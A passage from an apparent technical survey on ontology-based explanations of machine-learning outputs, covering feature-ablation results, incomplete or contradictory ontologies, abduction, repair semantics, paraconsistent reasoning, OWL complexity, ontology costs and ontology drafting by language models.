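| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity score cut that score by more than half but never changed the next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word always changed the word and barely affected the score. If a reasoner had used the detected toxicity as a premise to explain the word "removed", much of the evidence for that premise would have come from features with no visible effect on the word.

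The separation results partly from how Palit and colleagues chose the features. The first group excludes every feature that their tracing had linked to the next word, so removing that group was unlikely to change the word often. Detection and output are not fully separate, since removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score further and also changed the next word for 38 percent of prompts.

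The method also worked less well on the other model. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features that the tracing had linked to the probe's score left that score practically unchanged, so the tracing had evidently missed whatever supports the probe there. Palit and colleagues nevertheless call the effects consistent across the two models. They also looked only at the next word, so a concept with no effect on that word may still influence the rest of the answer.

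## Missing, wrong and costly knowledge

An explanation also depends on the axioms and facts that connect its concepts to the output, even if the learner uses those concepts. This knowledge may be incomplete, false or contradictory, and writing it can take years of work.

### How a fault reaches the explanation

Suppose the kitchen photograph *p* now contains only a microwave *a* and the sink *b*, and the ontology has no axiom that microwaves are cooking appliances. The learner correctly outputs "kitchen", but the reasoner can't derive it. The user sees the same result as for the mortuary, where the derivation failed because the label was wrong.

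Such a failure is weaker evidence of a wrong label when the ontology has more gaps. Suppose a learner labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the reasoner derives none of the 50 wrong labels and nine tenths of the correct ones. The reasoner then fails on 145 photographs, and the learner was right about 95 of them, or about two thirds.

A false axiom is more dangerous, because it can make a wrong output look well founded. If the ontology includes an axiom that anything containing a sink is a kitchen, and the learner labels a bathroom "kitchen", the reasoner validly derives that label from the bathroom's sink. The user can catch the error only by reading the axiom in the justification and recognizing that it is false.

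Adding a true axiom that conflicts with a false one can expose the error. *Logical Neural Networks* (2020) put a false axiom into a test ontology about universities, misstating what kinds of thing a certain relation connects. It also added the true axiom that nothing is both a person and a university. The false axiom then led to a contradiction, so the paper's program located it, gave it less weight and answered all 14 test queries correctly. The paper tested only errors that take little reasoning to detect.

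An unresolved contradiction is a separate fault, because it makes the ontology entail every statement. Suppose a detector labels object *a* both "stove" and "oven", and the ontology states that nothing is both. No interpretation satisfies all these statements, so there is no model in which any other statement is false. The reasoner can therefore derive that *p* is a kitchen, that it is not a kitchen, and that it is an airport.

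A justification for "airport" would consist of the two labels for *a* and the axiom that they exclude each other. A reader would notice that the justification has nothing to do with airports, but a program that checks only whether the output follows would report success for every output of the learner.

### Unrecorded facts

Ontologies in OWL follow the open-world assumption, which treats a statement that nobody has recorded or derived as unknown. Many databases and rule systems follow the closed-world assumption and treat such a statement as false. Suppose a rule says that a room with a sink and no cooking appliance is a bathroom.

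| Recorded about the room | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|
| A sink | no conclusion | bathroom |
| A sink and a stove | kitchen | kitchen |
| A sink, and a statement that there is no cooking appliance | bathroom | bathroom |

If a detector misses the stove in a kitchen, the closed-world system explains that the room is a bathroom because it has no cooking appliance. The system withdraws this conclusion if the stove is recorded later. An OWL reasoner never withdraws a conclusion when facts are added, but it fails to derive many sensible conclusions.

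The train ontology of de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite defines an empty train as one that has at least one empty wagon and has only empty wagons and locomotives. An OWL reasoner can't derive that a train is empty from a record of three empty wagons, because the train might have a fourth wagon. OWL also allows two names for the same object, so the reasoner can derive a freight train from two recorded freight wagons only if someone also states that they are different wagons.

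De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite avoid both problems by detecting empty trains and freight trains directly. They also record each undetected concept as a negative fact, which applies a closed-world assumption to the few concepts that have mapping networks. This is reasonable when the detectors are accurate, but an open-world assumption is safer for a list of objects that an annotator compiled in a hurry.

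### Adding the missing fact

Abduction can restore a missing derivation by proposing facts to add, as with the overlooked sink. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two restrictions on these facts besides the ban on restating the conclusion. The facts must be consistent with the ontology, and sometimes they may use only certain terms.

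In one example, a patient has passed out and a glucose monitor shows a high level. In the ontology, a high level together with an insulin overdose leads to a diabetic coma. A high or low level also means a glycaemic crisis, which leads to a coma when combined with ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood. Adding either the overdose or the ketoacidosis to the high reading therefore explains the coma.

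The overdose axiom is medically doubtful because insulin lowers blood glucose, so an overdose would fit a low reading better. Haak and colleagues use it only to illustrate the logic, but abduction can turn a questionable axiom like this one into a formally correct hypothesis.

An explanation completed by abduction is conditional on the facts it assumes. "It is a kitchen because it contains a stove and a sink" becomes "it would be a kitchen if it also contained a sink". The program assumes the sink because this makes the label derivable, so a successful derivation is no evidence that the sink exists. If the learner had wrongly labelled a bathroom "kitchen", the program would assume a stove in the same way. The only way to check the assumption is to look at the photograph again.

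*Why Not?* (2023) describes Evee, a set of plug-ins that list hypotheses for a missing conclusion. The user can add one to the ontology with one click and then see the proof. This is convenient for an engineer who knows the domain, but a user who keeps adding hypotheses until the label follows ends up with an ontology that agrees with the learner by construction.

### Removing facts that conflict

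When facts contradict each other, a program can remove some of them and keep the axioms. In this line of research, the remaining facts are called a repair if they are consistent and restoring any removed fact would cause a contradiction. *Exploiting Uncertainty for Querying Inconsistent Description Logics Knowledge Bases* (2023) points out that removing a minimal hitting set of the justifications for the contradiction produces a repair.

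If *a* has the labels "stove" and "oven", there are two repairs, one for each label. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) defines three ways to draw conclusions from several repairs. Under the brave semantics, a conclusion holds if it follows from at least one repair, and under the AR semantics, it must follow from every repair. Under the IAR semantics, it must follow from the facts that all repairs share.

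| Statement | Brave | AR | IAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is a stove | yes | no | no |
| *a* is a cooking appliance | yes | yes | no |
| *p* is a kitchen | yes | yes | no |
| *b* is a sink | yes | yes | yes |
| *p* is an airport | no | no | no |

An IAR explanation is the most secure because it uses only undisputed facts, but here those facts don't imply "kitchen". The AR explanation derives "kitchen" by cases, since the room is a kitchen whether *a* is a stove or an oven. A brave explanation shows only that some consistent selection of facts supports the output, and another selection may support an incompatible output.

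Haak and colleagues apply this to the unconscious patient. A finger-stick test now gives a low glucose reading, which contradicts the monitor's high one. The overdose explains the coma only in the repair that keeps the high reading. Ketoacidosis explains it in both repairs, because either reading means a glycaemic crisis. Haak and colleagues therefore advise a cautious doctor to investigate ketoacidosis first.

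Suppose the ontology states that outdoor places have neither ceilings nor carpets, but the detectors report an outdoor place with both. Removing either "outdoor" or both the ceiling and the carpet would repair the contradiction. A program that removes the fewest facts would remove "outdoor". This is a good choice if the detectors' errors are independent, but a single misleading pattern could have triggered both the ceiling and carpet detectors.

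When the detected concepts contradict the network's output, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest belief revision, which removes as few observations as possible. For image *i*₁, a missed freight train led the reasoner to contradict the network. Removing ¬FreightTrain(*i*₁) resolves the conflict, but the remaining facts don't entail type B, so the program must also add FreightTrain(*i*₁) by abduction.

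The two steps together produce the correct justification, but only by rejecting a detector's result because it conflicts with the network's output. If the network had wrongly labelled a long train without freight as type B, the same steps would have produced the same justification, which would have been false. An explanation repaired to fit an output therefore can't be used to check that output.

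Deleting a false axiom may also remove true conclusions. *Repairing Networks of EL⊥ Ontologies using Weakening and Completing* (2024) replaces the axiom with a weaker one, by narrowing its condition or broadening its conclusion. For example, "whatever contains a sink is a kitchen" could become "whatever contains a sink has a water supply". The second step, completing, looks for stronger axioms that are still true. An expert has to validate the candidates, so the paper reports how many there are for each false axiom. The test ontologies had only 36 to 140 classes.

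### Reasoning with the contradiction left in

Another approach keeps all the facts and changes the logic. *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko, 2024) uses four truth values: true, false, both and neither. In its example, a university has recorded that Ann is an associate professor and the head of a chair. In the ontology, heads of chairs are full professors, no full professor is an associate professor, and no professor is a course. In classical logic, these statements together entail that Ann is a course.

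With four truth values, "Ann is an associate professor" is both true and false, but this contradiction no longer implies unrelated statements, such as that Ann is a course. Bienvenu and colleagues also let users ask whether a statement is exactly true, meaning supported by the evidence and contradicted by nothing. An explanation could therefore mark which of its premises are disputed.

In exchange, the reasoner loses some ordinary inferences. If a train is of type B and is not a passenger train, a classical reasoner concludes that it is a long freight train. With four truth values, "passenger train" may be both true and false of the same train, so its being false doesn't establish that the train is a long freight train.

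Ontology designers also have to decide which contradictions to tolerate. "Every full professor is a non-associate professor" and "nothing is both a full and an associate professor" are equivalent in classical logic. In the four-valued logic, the first wording tolerates Ann's records, but the second leaves the ontology without a model. Bienvenu and colleagues suggest tolerating the contradiction in Ann's rank, since her promotion may be pending, but not a professor who is also a course.

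### Two correct vocabularies

Two ontologies without faults can still give different explanations. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compare them to coordinate systems. For example, the point 3 units to the right of the origin and 4 units up is on the circle of radius 5 around the origin. In Cartesian coordinates, this is because 3² + 4² = 5². In polar coordinates, it is because the point's distance from the origin, which is one of its coordinates, is 5. Both arguments are correct, but neither has to match how a person looking at a drawing saw that the point was on the circle.

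The same can happen with a type B train that has three wagons, one holding a hexagon and another a diamond. Type B follows from an ontology of transport because the train is a long freight train, and from an ontology of shapes because the train has three wagons, at least two of which hold figures other than circles.

When two derivations of the same output differ, a user can check whether the premises of one entail the premises of the other. Here, axioms that define freight wagons and long trains by their shapes connect the two vocabularies, so the facts about shapes entail that the train is long and carries freight. The reverse does not hold, because a train with just two long freight wagons is also a long freight train. The derivations are therefore the same argument at two levels of detail, and the more detailed one covers fewer trains.

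If no such connection exists, the user has two separate arguments for the output. One ontology might define a kitchen by its stove and sink, and another as a room where people prepare meals. Neither derivation shows which definition the learner follows, if it follows either. Testing the learner on a photograph of a kitchen showroom could help, because a showroom has a stove and sink but nobody cooks there. If one ontology entails "kitchen" and the other "not a kitchen", either some premise is false or the two ontologies use the word differently. The user should compare the definitions before concluding that the learner is wrong.

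The axioms that connect vocabularies can also be false. Confalonieri and Guizzardi use the example of a heart patient to show how an ontology can simplify an explanation for lay readers. They replace two findings, asymptomatic chest pain and an upsloping peak segment, with "high blood pressure", which their small ontology defines as the combination of the two. But a patient with normal blood pressure could have both findings, and the simplified explanation would then be wrong even if the detailed one was right.

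### The price of expressive power

Richer ontologies support more explanations but take more computation. In OWL 2 without restrictions, no program can always determine whether a statement follows from an ontology. OWL 2 DL, the version based on description logic, restricts the language so that a program can, and its profiles are smaller languages that allow faster reasoning. The table gives the worst-case complexity of checking an ontology's consistency.

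| Language | Worst case | Example of what it cannot state |
|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 DL | nondeterministic double exponential time | (all the kitchen and train axioms are possible) |
| OWL 2 EL | polynomial time | every type B train is a passenger train or a long freight train |
| OWL 2 RL | polynomial time | every kitchen contains some sink, even an unrecorded one |
| OWL 2 QL | logarithmic memory, hence polynomial time | whatever contains a cooking appliance and a sink is a kitchen |

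Double exponential growth means roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps for an input of size *n*. For *n* = 10, the number of steps has over 300 digits. Most real ontologies are far easier to reason over than the worst case, but some methods call the reasoner so often that even moderate delays add up, as in DL-Learner's two-hour runs.

The restrictions affect which explanations are possible. OWL 2 EL is enough to derive that a long freight train is of type B. But the derivation that *i*₁ was not of type B, which helped to locate a faulty detector, needs the axiom that EL cannot state. OWL 2 QL is based on a logic called DL-Lite. Haak and colleagues note that a single fact is always enough to support a derived class membership in DL-Lite, so no explanation in it can depend on a stove and a sink together.

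A bare class hierarchy is weaker still. It can place stoves under cooking appliances, but it has no relations, so it cannot derive a room's type from its contents. ECII can work with Wikipedia's category hierarchy because its search combines the categories. A bare hierarchy also cannot represent two classes as mutually exclusive, so a misplaced class never produces a contradiction and can go unnoticed.

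Tolerating errors also makes reasoning harder. In EL⊥, which extends EL with contradictions, checking whether a fact follows takes polynomial time. The check is NP-complete under the brave semantics and co-NP-complete under AR. Haak and colleagues prove that deciding whether there is an AR hypothesis that does not contain the conclusion itself is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which is thought to be harder still. Σ₂ᴾ consists of the complements of the problems in Π₂ᴾ, the class in Cooper and Amgoud's result.

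### What an ontology costs

In *Issues in learning an ontology from text* (2009), Brewster, Jupp and colleagues estimated the working hours that went into several biological ontologies. The last column shows the hours per class.

| Ontology | Classes | Hours | Hours per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 26,894 | over 160,000 | about 6 |
| Biomedical investigations (OBI) | 1,366 | 14,296 | 10.5 |
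| Metabolic pathways (BioPAX, level 1) | 28 | 9,900 | 354 |
| Influenza | 269 | 2,900 | 10.8 |
| Experimental factors | 1,420 | 1,440 | 1.0 |
| Animal behaviour | 305 | 800 | 2.6 |

Brewster and colleagues warn that the figures are only indicative. The number of classes is a poor guide to how much work an ontology takes. BioPAX has just 28 classes, but a core group worked on it half-time for two and a half years, and about eight other people joined regular calls and meetings. Brewster and colleagues also cite a cost of $16 million for the Gene Ontology up to about 2005. *Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (2020) gives an estimate of $120 million for Cyc, a general-purpose knowledge base, or $2 to $6 per axiom.

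Reusing an existing ontology saves only part of this work. *Moving the mountain*, a 2015 analysis of the effort of describing animal anatomy in a form that programs can process, found that ontology development took 40 percent of the total effort for one data set. The researchers had to add 243 terms even though good ontologies of vertebrate anatomy already existed. Confalonieri and Guizzardi consider it impractical to build a new ontology for every data set when time is short, but the alternative of mapping features to a general ontology requires human supervision and manual adjustment. Mining rules from data takes less work, but Yu and colleagues found that mined rules can fail on new records.

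Background knowledge also takes work to maintain, because what is known about a field changes. An explanation can become outdated when someone corrects an axiom it relied on. Chari and colleagues recommend that explanations include the provenance of their domain knowledge, including how people obtained it. If the provenance includes the ontology version, a user can find the explanations that need rechecking after a correction.

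### Ontologies drafted by language models

Automatic drafting of ontologies is older than language models. In 2009, Brewster and colleagues extracted an ontology of animal behaviour from journal articles with about 14 hours of human work, not counting evaluation. It had 18,055 terms and covered 73 percent of the relevant ones, but its precision was only 26 percent.

*Ontology Learning with LLMs* (Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on nine existing ontologies. The models received the names of the classes and relations and had to identify the axioms. The table shows averages over all models and prompts. Precision and recall compare the proposed axioms with those in the ontology, and F1 combines the two scores.

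| Kind of axiom | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class lies under another | 0.399 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| One relation lies under another | 0.109 | 0.102 | 0.106 |
| Two classes exclude each other | 0.114 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| What a relation can start from | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| What a relation can lead to | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.030 |

The best model, OpenAI's o1, had an average F1 of 0.197 across all kinds of axiom. For class hierarchies, the average F1 was 0.642 on FOAF, a widely used ontology about people that was probably in the models' training data, and 0.218 on an ontology about music.

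These scores understate the models' accuracy. Bakker and colleagues counted an axiom as wrong if the ontology did not state it directly, even if it followed from other axioms. Some rejected proposals may also be true axioms that the ontology omits, such as that two classes share no members. People find such axioms difficult too, and the study's own overview of axiom types swaps the formulas for what a relation can start from and what it can lead to.

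The newest models in the test date from April 2025, and models from late 2026 are far more capable. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gene Ontology editors already use AI agents for a growing number of routine tasks. It also describes an evaluation of DRAGON-AI, which uses a language model to draft definitions and axioms. More experienced curators were better at finding flaws in its definitions, so drafts that are cheap to produce still need expensive expert review.

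Language models can also supply facts. GOFlowLLM, another program that Wood and colleagues describe, processed 6,996 articles in 56.7 hours and proposed 1,826 new facts using Gene Ontology terms. Curators checked a sample and agreed with the chosen term in 86.7 percent of cases, so without review more than one in eight of the sampled facts would have entered the database with a term they did not accept. Review took an estimated 80 percent less time than usual because the program showed curators the relevant passages.

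False axioms in a draft may be harder to catch than false facts, because a reviewer cannot check a general statement against a single passage. The low scores for axioms stating that classes exclude each other are particularly concerning, because a draft with few of these axioms rarely contradicts itself. Its false axioms can therefore keep producing valid derivations of wrong outputs.
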